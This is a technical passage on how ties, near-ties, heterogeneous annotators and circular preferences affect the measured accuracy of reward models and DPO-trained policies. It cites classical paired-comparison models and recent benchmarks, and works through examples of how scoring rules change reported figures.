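The example assumes that we can compare one person's utility with another's. Choices alone don't justify this assumption, because a Bradley–Terry reward only describes how consistently someone chooses. A person who always picks the response with British spelling has a large reward difference but little at stake. Averaging such rewards gives more weight to people with consistent preferences, who aren't necessarily those with the most at stake.

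### One average or separate models?

Shirali and colleagues defend averaging people's rewards when a single policy must serve everyone. The system may not know who its user is, and on questions of truth or safety a common standard may matter more than individual taste. They show that, under mild assumptions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on arbitrary features of the reward scale, and they see equal weights as the natural choice. They add that the choice of weights is social and political, and that policymakers might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

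This is an argument for averaging rewards, which pooled DPO doesn't do. To compute the average, developers need to know something about who made each choice. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type of user, averaging the models' scores, relabeling the dataset with those averages and then running DPO. This still produces one policy for everyone, but developers have to train and store several reward models.

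They looked for a way to avoid the separate models, but found that with more than three user types, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy for the average reward has to ignore every pair on which the types disagree. They tried such a loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The implicit reward matched the order of average rewards on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO on pooled labels. For explicit reward models, the figures were 93.9% and 89.6%.

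The case for separate policies is stronger when a compromise suits nobody. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) simulates two annotators with opposite tastes in coffee temperature. Their pooled choices are close to 50/50 over wide ranges of temperature, and a model that assumes a single annotator matches neither person's preferences.

The main obstacle is that each person supplies few labels. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) studied how 1,394 PRISM participants used the rating scale, fitting a slope and an offset to convert a reward model's scores into each person's ratings. Fitting each person separately reduced the prediction error by 7.0% compared with one fit for everybody. Moving each person's slope and offset partway towards the average, and further for people with less data, reduced it by 8.6%. Demographic groups were a poor substitute for individuals.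 Of six characteristics, only gender had an effect that survived correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in one of the two parameters.

Raj's method can't represent opposite tastes, though. It adjusts each person's scores with a positive slope and an offset, which never change the order of two responses, so accuracy was 68.34% with or without the adjustments. To predict that two people will choose differently, a model must be able to rank the same responses differently for each of them.

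Such a model is only useful if people's choices are stable. If someone would answer differently next week, the model learns noise. Developers can check this first by collecting repeated judgements on only a small part of the dataset. With 200 independent repeats, they could estimate how often people contradict themselves to within about 7 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to distinguish the unsure population at the start of this section from the two firm groups.

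## What do ties and near-ties do to the figure?

They pull it towards 50%. If annotators see no difference between two responses but have to pick one, the label is a coin toss, and no model can expect to match more than half of such labels. Accuracy therefore depends on how many of these pairs the test set contains. Here is an example with 1,000 pairs:

| | Pairs | Ranked correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
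| Clear preferences | 700 | 595 | 85% |
| Near-ties | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 745 | 74.5% |

A developer who removes the near-ties before testing can report 85% for the same model. A weaker model that gets 80% of the clear pairs right will seem better than this one if only its developer removed them.

### Declared ties, forced choices and weak preferences

Annotators can declare a tie if the form has an option such as "about the same". Without that option they have to choose, so the data show a winner even when the responses seemed equal. Other close pairs reflect a weak but real preference, such as when 60% of annotators would choose response A. Annotators are also less likely to repeat a choice when their preference is weak, as the three-day retest in the previous section suggested.

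*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) reprints the results of an experiment in which thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time. They answered on a seven-point scale from a strong preference for one brand to a strong preference for the other. Of the 300 answers, 43 were "no preference" and 52 were mild preferences. A form with only two options would have recorded the 43 ties as wins and would not have distinguished the mild preferences from the 205 stronger ones.

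Language model developers often remove close pairs before training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the Llama 3 team discarded pairs with similar responses. The Qwen2 team sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only those that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

Other datasets keep tied pairs. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 17% of pairs in UltraFeedback, whose scores come from language models, have equal scores. If a test set contains that many pairs with arbitrary labels, a model that gets all the remaining pairs right has an expected accuracy of 91.5%. A model whose accuracy on the tied pairs is well above 50% has probably learned how the developers broke the ties, for example by always choosing the same company's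 response.

Users may declare a tie between two models that aren't equally good. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, users ask a question, compare two models' answers, and can call a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that how difficult and subjective the question is predicts draws better than how close the models' ratings are. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made predictions 1% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, even though the test still included draws.

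### Two models of ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for a tie. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended it in 1967 by supposing that people can't perceive very small differences. A judge forms a noisy impression of the difference between two items and declares a tie if it is below a threshold. For responses with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, this gives

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+\nu e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2-\log\nu)$$

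$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}{(e^{r_1}+\nu e^{r_2})(e^{r_2}+\nu e^{r_1})}$$

The threshold is $\log\nu$. With $\nu=1$ there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equal responses tie with probability $(\nu-1)/(\nu+1)$, which is one third for $\nu=2$.

Roger Davidson proposed a different extension in 1970. He wanted the odds of one item winning over the other to stay as they are in the Bradley–Terry model, so he added a separate term for ties:

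$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+\nu\sqrt{e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+\nu\sqrt{e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}}$$

If the rewards are equal and $\nu=1$, the three terms in the denominator are the same size, so a tie has a probability of one third. In general, equal responses tie with probability $\nu/(2+\nu)$. (Chen, Yang and colleagues write $2\nu$ where this formula has $\nu$, so their $\nu=1$ makes equal responses tie half the time.)

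The two models differ when one response is better. Both versions below give equal responses a one-in-three chance of a tie, but here the first response's reward is higher by 2:

| Model | First wins | Tie | Second wins | First wins, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 2 | 79% | 15% | 6% | 93% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 88% |

The last column shows what happens if developers discard the ties and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the rest. The fitted difference is still 2 if annotators behave as Davidson assumed, but grows to about 2.5 if they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed. The order of the responses doesn't change, so accuracy is unaffected, but the model's predictions will be overconfident about how people choose when they can call a tie.

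Counting a tie as half a win for each side is a common alternative to dropping it. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, show that Davidson's model treats ties in much the same way, because its estimates depend only on each item's wins plus half its ties, and on the total number of ties. The choice of method may matter little in practice. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) analysed 303 students' preferences among six universities and estimated London's advantage over Stockholm as 0.982 when she split the "no preference" answers evenly and 0.998 when she modelled them with a threshold.

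In both classical models, the chance of a tie depends only on the difference between the rewards. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, points out that ties may be more likely between strong competitors and builds a model of this with chess in mind. Two excellent answers to a question may likewise tie more often than two bad ones.

Thresholds can also separate weak preferences from strong ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train explicit reward models on graded labels and learn from the data how large a reward difference corresponds to "slightly better" or "significantly better". Earlier developers set such values by hand. The Llama 2 team, for example, tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades of preference.

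### Scoring rules

Suppose the annotators in the example could declare ties and did so on the 300 close pairs. The same model then has four different accuracies:

| Rule | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 595/700 | 85% |
| Give half credit for each tie | (595 + 150)/1,000 | 74.5% |
| Treat a tie as a third outcome, with no threshold | 595/1,000 | 59.5% |
| Treat a tie as a third outcome, with a threshold | (540 + 200)/1,000 | 74% |

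Under the last rule, the model predicts a tie whenever the reward margin is within some threshold of zero. The calculation assumes that 200 of the 300 ties fall within the threshold, along with 100 clear pairs, 55 of which the model had ranked correctly. The model therefore gains 200 correct ties and loses 55 correct rankings.

Giving ties half credit always ranks models in the same order as dropping ties, if the test pairs are the same. When 30% of the pairs are ties, the half-credit score is 15 points plus 0.7 times the accuracy on clear pairs, so a 5-point lead shrinks to 3.5 points and the highest possible score is 85%. Only scoring rules that include a tie as a third outcome test whether a model can recognize one.

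Researchers who evaluate machine translation have the same problem, because human raters often give two translations the same score while automatic metrics almost never do. *Ties Matter* (2023) treats each metric as a classifier with three possible outputs and proposes tie calibration, which chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. This allows a fair comparison between metrics that produce ties and metrics that don't. The paper also calculates precision and recall for ties. In the example, the model predicted 300 ties and 200 were real, so its precision is 67%. There were 300 real ties in total, so its recall is also 67%.

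If developers choose the threshold on the test pairs, the score will be slightly too high, so they should choose it on other pairs. With implicit rewards, $\beta$ scales the margins, so the threshold also has to suit $\beta$. Unlike ordinary accuracy, accuracy with a fixed threshold changes with $\beta$.

### Accuracy on weak and strong preferences

Two models with very different accuracies may differ mainly on weak preferences. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with a variant of DPO. Their method uses labels for which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference, and trains the model to give that pair the larger implicit reward margin.

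The training set had two versions. In one, every preference pair appeared equally often as the stronger of the two pairs matched together. In the other, pairs were matched at random, so those with a strong preference were more often the stronger of the two.

| Training | Implicit reward accuracy | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Every pair equally often | 80.0% | 57.8% |
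| Random matching | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The version with 80% accuracy did better on pairs with a small difference in score and worse on pairs with a large one. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to noisy weak preferences, which would explain its lower win rate. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback judged that win rate, but the same version also had the lower length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, at 12.3% compared with 14.2%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have picked the version with the lower win rates.

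### Training on tied pairs

If each response in a pair would win half the time, ideal DPO training gives the pair a reward margin of zero, and the policy keeps the reference model's probability ratio. Equal rewards are correct for an even split under the Bradley–Terry model, though Nath and colleagues count them as a weakness of DPO. However, a single label per pair doesn't show that the split is even, so training still pushes the margin up.

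Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of adding tied pairs to training. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic translation metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two non-identical translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO kept the policy closer to the reference model but made its translations worse.

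They then replaced the Bradley–Terry model in the DPO loss with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's. For a pair labeled as a tie, the new loss is lowest at a margin of zero. With either model, a policy trained on clear and tied pairs together was about as good as one trained with DPO on the clear pairs alone, and it stayed closer to the reference model.

The table shows how well three of the policies separated new clear pairs from new tied ones at $\beta=0.1$. The Rao–Kupper model with $\nu=3$ classified a pair as tied if a tie was the most likely outcome, which happens when the margin is within about 0.85 of zero.

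| Training | Clear pairs identified | Tied pairs identified | Standard deviation of margins on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87% | 33% | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72% | 62% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 75% | 72% | 1.3 |

After DPO training on clear pairs alone, the model predicted a preference close to 0% or 100% for most tied pairs. A test set without ties would not have shown this. But pairs counted as ties because their BLEURT scores were nearly equal, and a human translator might still see a clear difference between the two translations.

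### The ties subset of RewardBench 2

Most benchmarks assume that one response is better, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, includes 102 prompts that each have several equally correct answers. "Name a color of the rainbow", for instance, has seven.

The score has an accuracy part and a margin part. A model passes the accuracy part if every correct answer gets a higher reward than every incorrect one. It passes the margin part if the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose the correct answers "red" and "blue" get rewards of 9 and 4, and the highest-scoring incorrect answer gets 2. The model passes the accuracy part but fails the margin part, because the gap is 2 and the spread is 5.

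Ties count for one sixth of the overall score, so leaving them out can change which model looks better. These averages come from the published results:

| Model | All six subsets | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b (language model judge) | 80.5 | 78.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (explicit reward model) | 78.4 | 79.5 |

Some researchers leave ties out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the ties subset, which doesn't fit its evaluation setting, and uses the remaining 1,763 of the 1,865 cases. Its averages are therefore not comparable with those on the full benchmark.

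### Why continuous rewards always break ties

A reward model, implicit or explicit, computes a real number from all the words in a response. Two different texts almost never get exactly the same number, except through rounding, so one of them almost always ranks higher.

A reward model can give two correct answers very different scores. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019 and scored several answers with Skywork V1, an explicit reward model. Novak Djokovic got −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, got −19.3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap means people would choose Farah over Djokovic about once in 66 million comparisons. Jack Sock, who didn't win anything that year, scored higher than Farah, at −18.8.

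Viswanathan and colleagues propose two measures in place of accuracy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest reward difference that still counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better response gets a reward more than $\varepsilon$ above that of a worse one. Specificity is the chance that the rewards of two equally good responses differ by no more than $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0$, a model with a specificity of zero can still have perfect discriminative ability, and so perfect accuracy on an ordinary benchmark.

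Raising $\varepsilon$ increases specificity but lowers discriminative ability. Suppose good responses are worth 1 and bad ones 0, and the reward model adds a random error between −0.5 and 0.5. Every good response still outranks every bad one. Discriminative ability is then $1-\varepsilon^2/2$ and specificity is $\varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)$. Their average is highest at $\varepsilon=2/3$, where discriminative ability is 78% and specificity is 89%. Rounding each reward to 0 or 1 would make both 100%.

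Real reward models don't come with a known cut-off, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate how uncertain each reward is. They score every response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the network's units, then group responses whose rewards are probably close. Each group gets a whole-number reward according to its rank. On the RewardBench 2 ties subset, with $\varepsilon$ set to 10% of the spread of rewards for each prompt, this had the following effect on four explicit reward models:

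| Reward model | Discriminative ability, before → after | Specificity, before → after | Official ties score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99% → 97% | 42% → 53% | 80 → 70 |
| Skywork V2 | 98% → 96% | 45% → 50% | 71 → 57 |
| GRM | 97% → 83% | 41% → 79% | 68 → 45 |
| ArmoRM | 93% → 85% | 35% → 56% | 49 → 44 |

The official score fell in every case, mainly because a model fails the accuracy part of a prompt if even one correct answer is in the same group as an incorrect one. Whether grouping is an improvement therefore depends on how much an arbitrary preference matters compared with a missed difference.

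### Harm in later training

Arbitrary preferences matter more when a reward model trains a policy. Many reinforcement learning algorithms compare each response's reward with the average for the same prompt, and some also divide the difference by the standard deviation. If four equally good responses get rewards of 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.01, the normalized values are −1, −1, 1 and 1, as if two responses had been right and two wrong. Random differences would average out over many prompts, but the policy can learn a consistent preference for an irrelevant feature.

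Viswanathan and colleagues created such a feature deliberately. They trained a reward model on pairs, 80% of which favoured following instructions and 20% of which favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on its rewards at first got better at following instructions, then worse as it filled its answers with hedges. A policy trained on the grouped rewards hedged less and kept most of its ability to follow instructions.

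They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four existing reward models and tested it on mathematics and instruction following. Grouping gave clearly better results in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they report no significant losses in the others. But each setting had only three runs, and some results varied widely. With Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, the average score on the MATH benchmark fell from 51.6 to 33.4 with grouping because one run failed. This didn't count as a significant loss because the standard deviation was 28.3.

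Implicit rewards can cause similar harm when developers use them to label pairs for another round of DPO. If the responses are equally good, that round trains the policy on a preference that nobody has. Discarding pairs with small margins helps only if the margins on ties are small, and DPO on clear pairs alone often made those margins large.

### What a report of accuracy should say

Readers need to know whether annotators could declare a tie and how the developers scored ties. If the developers removed close pairs, they should report how many they removed and how they identified them, because annotators' ratings, another model's scores and the tested model's own margins select different pairs.

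Filtering by the tested model's own margins is the most misleading, because each model then has a different test set. In the example, removing the 300 pairs below the threshold would leave 600 clear pairs, 540 of them ranked correctly, and 100 near-ties, about 50 of them ranked correctly. Accuracy would be 84%, almost the same as on all 700 clear pairs. But the developer would have removed 100 clear pairs on which the model was right only 55% of the time.

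The most useful report gives the accuracy and number of pairs for each strength of preference, so readers can calculate the accuracy for any mixture. If a developer reports only 85% accuracy after removing 30% of pairs, readers can't calculate the accuracy on the full set. It would be 74.5% if the model ranked half of the removed pairs correctly, or 77.5% if it ranked 60% of them correctly.

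## What if preferences run in circles?

An annotator might prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Rewards are numbers, so if A's reward is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's. Preferences that follow this rule are called transitive. The annotator's preferences don't follow it, so an implicit reward can get at most two of the three comparisons right.

DPO training does not reach even that accuracy. If the three labels appear equally often in the training data, the average loss is lowest when all three implicit rewards are equal. The ideal policy then produces the three responses in the same proportions as the reference model. If each tie counts as half correct, its accuracy is 50%.

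Only cycles can stop a score from matching a fixed set of choices. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) notes that if someone's preferences among finitely many options are transitive, some scale reproduces their order.

### Counting circular triads

Kendall and Babington Smith, who devised the agreement coefficient $u$, also studied cycles in their 1940 paper. A circular triad is a set of three items judged A over B, B over C and C over A. Three comparisons have eight possible results, of which six give an order and two are circular (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995, *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*). Someone who tosses a coin for every answer will, on average, make a quarter of all triads circular without having any preferences.

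There is a quick way to count the circular triads when one person has compared every pair among $n$ items. In a triad that isn't circular, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with $a$ wins does this in $\binom{a}{2}$ triads. Subtracting these from the total leaves the circular ones:

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{a_i}{2}$$

The coefficient of consistence compares $T$ with the largest number possible, which is $n(n^2-1)/24$ for odd $n$ and $n(n^2-4)/24$ for even $n$:

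$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

Suppose two annotators each compare five responses to a prompt. Both follow the order A, B, C, D, E, except that the first chooses C over A and the second chooses E over A.

| Exception | Wins for A, B, C, D, E | Circular triads | Coefficient of consistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
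| E over A | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.4 |

In the first row, the formula gives 10 − (3 + 3 + 3) = 1 circular triad. In the second, it gives 10 − (3 + 3 + 1) = 3. Coin tosses would produce 2.5 on average, so the second annotator seems less consistent than random choice, even though only one of their choices breaks a perfect order.

In Kendall and Babington Smith's example, a dog chose between six foods, two at a time. The documentation page *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency* reproduces the results. Meat and chocolate each won four comparisons, biscuit, pear and cheese two each, and apple one. The dog's choices contained 5 of a possible 8 circular triads, giving a coefficient of consistency of 0.375. Random choices would also produce 5 on average.

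Small sets of items make poor tests of consistency. Coin tosses produce a perfect order 37.5% of the time with four items and 12% with five, so even an annotator with no cycles can't pass a test at the 5% level with so few items. Iida (2009), in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, lists the most circular triads a person can have and still pass: 1 for six items, 3 for seven, 7 for eight and 13 for nine.

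### Slater's measure

In 1961 Patrick Slater proposed counting judgements instead of triads. His measure, $i$, is the smallest number of judgements one must reverse to obtain an order. It is 1 for both annotators in the table, since reversing the exception is enough.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) uses a more extreme case to show how misleading the number of cyclic triads can be. If someone's choices among 102 objects follow numerical order except for one reversed pair, they can contain one cyclic triad or 100, depending on how far apart the two reversed objects are.

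Slater's measure also gives the cost to a reward model. A reward puts the responses in some order, and every order disagrees with at least $i$ of the judgements. The highest accuracy on one person's comparisons of $n$ items is therefore

$$1 - \frac{i}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

This is 90% for both annotators. For the dog it is 87%, because reversing two of the 15 choices (apple over meat, and one of the three in the cycle of biscuit, pear and cheese) makes all 15 fit a single ranking.

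These figures measure how well an order can fit existing labels, not how well it would predict new ones. If someone labels each pair among three responses by tossing a coin, the best order chosen afterwards fits 92% of those labels on average, but any order would predict only half of the next set on average.

Several orders can also fit the judgements equally well. A three-item cycle has three such orders, each contradicting one judgement. Nurmi (2014), in *Are We Done with Preference Rankings*, reprints a case with seven options in which the two best orders each contradict 4 of the 21 judgements. Option B is first in one order and last in the other. Two reward models could thus have the same 81% accuracy, while best-of-n sampling would always pick B with one and never with the other.

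When a person has judged each pair several times, some of these ties disappear. Maas and colleagues keep the choices the person made every time and reverse the less stable ones. They treat a cycle among the stable choices as possibly genuine and recommend looking at the data again before imposing an order.

### Three consistent annotators and a circular majority

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. The first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, and together they form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

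The table shows the expected accuracy on labels from one randomly chosen annotator. The reward ranks the responses A, B, C, while the pairwise predictor can choose a winner for each pair separately.

| Pair | Majority choice | Reward | Pairwise predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B and C | B | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A and C | C | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Average | | 5/9 | 2/3 |

The reward's accuracy of 5/9, or 56%, is the highest that any single score can reach here. If the test labels are majority votes of all three annotators, the highest possible accuracy is 67% for a single score and 100% for a model that judges each pair separately. All three responses have the same Borda count, so ideal DPO training again gives them equal rewards.

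With three responses and annotators who each rank them consistently, this gap can't exceed 11 percentage points. Each annotator agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the three majority shares add up to at most 200%, and the smallest is at most two thirds. A reward that goes against the smallest majority is, at worst, right on that pair one third of the time instead of two thirds. Averaged over the three pairs, that is a loss of one ninth. If an annotator's own preferences are circular, the loss can be three times as large.

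The paradox can also occur within one person. Nurmi replaces the three voters with three criteria, such as a university's research, teaching and outside influence. Someone who gives the criteria equal weight and prefers whichever university wins on two of them can have cyclic preferences. Nurmi argues that such preferences are reasonable, since the reasons for preferring A to B may differ from those for preferring B to C.

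### Why two responses per prompt can't reveal a cycle

To find a cycle, one needs labels for all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt. Some reward matches the label whichever response is preferred, and rewards for different prompts don't constrain one another because DPO never compares them. So even 100% accuracy on such a dataset wouldn't be evidence that people's preferences are transitive.

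Collecting more responses per prompt doesn't reveal circular preferences if developers gather scores or rankings and turn them into pairs. If an annotator scores four responses 9, 7, 6 and 2, the six resulting preference pairs can't contain a cycle. The annotator might still have chosen differently if shown the responses two at a time.

### Do people have circular preferences?

Tversky described a plausible habit that produces them. People compare options on the quality they care about most, but ignore small differences and let a second quality decide. Suppose an annotator chooses the response with fewer factual errors if the difference is at least two, and otherwise chooses the shorter response:

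| Response | Errors | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 300 |
| B | 1 | 200 |
| C | 2 | 100 |

The annotator prefers B to A and C to B, because each is shorter than the one before and has only one more error. But the annotator prefers A to C, because C has two more errors than A.

To test the idea, Tversky made five gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the chances only as sectors on a disc, so small differences were easy to overlook. Tversky used a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students to select eight who seemed likely to have circular preferences. These eight then judged every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks.

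One participant chose the first gamble over the second in 75% of trials, the second over the third in 85%, the third over the fourth in 80%, and the fourth over the fifth in 85%, but chose the first over the fifth in only 15%. By Tversky's tests, five of the eight participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, the rule that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must also choose A over C at least half the time. Afterwards, the participants said they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

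Regenwetter and colleagues object that one person's most frequent choices can form a circle for the same reason that majority votes can. They imagine an academic adviser who always picks the meeting place nearest to that day's classroom. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over a term, the adviser chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, although each choice follows from a consistent order.

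They therefore test a different condition. If a person always has some consistent order in mind, even one that changes from day to day, the shares of the time they choose A over B, B over C and C over A can't add up to more than 200%. The adviser is exactly at this limit. Someone whose shares are 90%, 90% and 30% exceeds it, with a total of 210%, even though their majority choices rank A first, B second and C third.

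Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed 107 datasets, each with choices from many people, and found only 12 outside the permitted range, four of them significantly. That is about what chance would produce if all the preferences were transitive. They give these results less weight than studies of individuals, because some of the experiments let people revise earlier choices.

However, passing the test is weak evidence of transitivity. Someone who follows the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A half the time and the reverse cycle the other half would choose each response in a pair 50% of the time. The three shares add up to 150%, well within the limit, even though the person never has a consistent order in mind.

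The first of Tversky's participants described above doesn't pass. They chose the first gamble over the third in 70% of trials, the third over the fifth in 60%, and the fifth over the first in 85%, for a total of 215%. With 20 trials per pair, chance could produce some excess, and researchers still disagree about how many of the eight participants had circular preferences. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews the reanalyses. One from 1985 found an error in Tversky's statistics and confirmed only one of the five violations. A later Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six participants, and strong evidence against changing but consistent orders for three.

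Ranyard and colleagues also summarize four replications with the same kind of gambles. For about a quarter of participants, these gave strong evidence against the idea that they were switching between consistent orders. *Risky decision making*, by contrast, reports that recent attempts did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to produce cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices. Peterson and Brown (1998), in *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*, asked people to choose between ordinary goods and sums of money, and the results supported transitivity.

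The experiments with gambles are good evidence that some people have circular preferences in some situations. We can't infer from them how common cycles are among responses to a typical prompt, since the researchers designed the gambles to produce cycles.

### How many cycles come from noise?

*Paired Comparison Intransitivity* (Johanson and Gips, 1993) reports a survey, not designed to find cycles, in which high school principals compared nine traits of job candidates in pairs. The 203 principals who completed all 36 comparisons had an average of 3.85 circular triads among the 84 triads, and 39 of these principals had none. Random answers would have given an average of 21.

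Occasional slips could explain an average this low. Suppose a person has a fixed order but gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, independently each time. A triad becomes circular if only the comparison between its first and last items is wrong, or if only the other two are. The probability is

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

An error rate of 5% would make 4.75% of triads circular, slightly more than the principals' 4.6%.

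The same person would contradict an earlier answer with probability $2e(1-e)$. Under these assumptions, the share of circular triads is half the share of repeated questions on which people change their answer. In the small retest of personalized chatbot responses described earlier, people changed their answers in 32% of cases. At that rate, 16% of triads would be circular even if everyone had a fixed order of preference. The real figure should usually be lower, because the first and last items of a triad are easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones.

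Noise can differ between people and between topics. Hendel (1977), in *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments*, gave 634 students three sets of comparisons, on vocational needs, partners and food. The number of circular triads depended on both the respondent and the topic. Among the principals, those who had first named an intellectual trait as the most desirable averaged 5.67 circular triads, compared with 3.64 for those who had named an emotional one. Johanson and Gips suggest that the first group found the choices harder because they valued intellectual traits but mostly chose emotional ones in the comparisons.

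### Cycles in panels and in language model judges

In TASTE, the dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated images, five designers compared four images for each prompt, so the majority preferences can be tested for cycles. Zhu and colleagues found at least one cycle on 6.2% to 15.0% of prompts across the nine criteria. The rate would have been 21.1% if each designer had submitted a random but consistent order.

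Only four of the nine rates are significantly below chance individually. Across all the criteria, though, about 84 of 720 prompts have a cycle, compared with about 152 expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues made the same calculation for other data, drawing four items and five people at a time. The cycle rate was 10.7% for types of sushi, 14.6% for films and 6.0% for photo-style images.

They conclude that the designers share a weak common order and don't belong to factions with incompatible tastes. Low cycle rates don't rule out such factions. If some designers rank the images ABCD and the rest rank them DCBA, whichever group has more members on a panel of five wins every comparison, so the majority's preferences never form a cycle even though the two groups have opposite tastes. Only factions with at least three different orders, like Condorcet's, can raise the rate.

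No individual designer has a circular triad in the released data, which is surprising across thousands of rankings. The procedure may partly explain this consistency, because designers kept comparing images until their ranking was settled.

We can estimate how much majority cycles limit a reward's accuracy. Reversing a single preference can turn any cyclic set of preferences among four items into a ranking, so a reward can match at least five of the six majority labels on every prompt. With cycles on 11.7% of prompts, a single score for each image could match about 98% of all majority labels. Some of the remaining 2% must come from close votes in small panels.

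Language model judges also have circular preferences. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues studied AlpacaEval, where a judge compares each model's responses with those of one baseline model. They found that cycles made the ranking depend on the choice of baseline. To address this, they still gave each model a single score, but estimated it by comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

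Many of a judge's cycles may come from the order in which it receives the responses. Zhu and colleagues tested six vision-language models as judges of the designs. When the two images swapped places, the models chose the same position, and therefore the other image, in 44% to 87% of pairs. If a judge's other answers all fit a single ranking and the images appear in random positions, a position bias of 44% produces an error rate of 22%, which would make 17% of triads circular. With a position bias of 87%, nearly 25% of triads would be circular, about as many as if the judge tossed a coin. Anyone measuring cycles should therefore first run every comparison in both orders.

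### Preference models without a single score

A general preference model predicts the winner of each pair without first giving each response a single reward. The simplest kind reads both responses together and outputs the probability that the first is preferred. It can represent any cycle, but comparing every pair among 100 responses to a prompt takes 4,950 runs, whereas a reward model needs only 100.

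*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) avoids most of this cost by giving each response a list of numbers. In the smallest version, a response has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the model predicts

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(a_1b_2 - b_1a_2)$$

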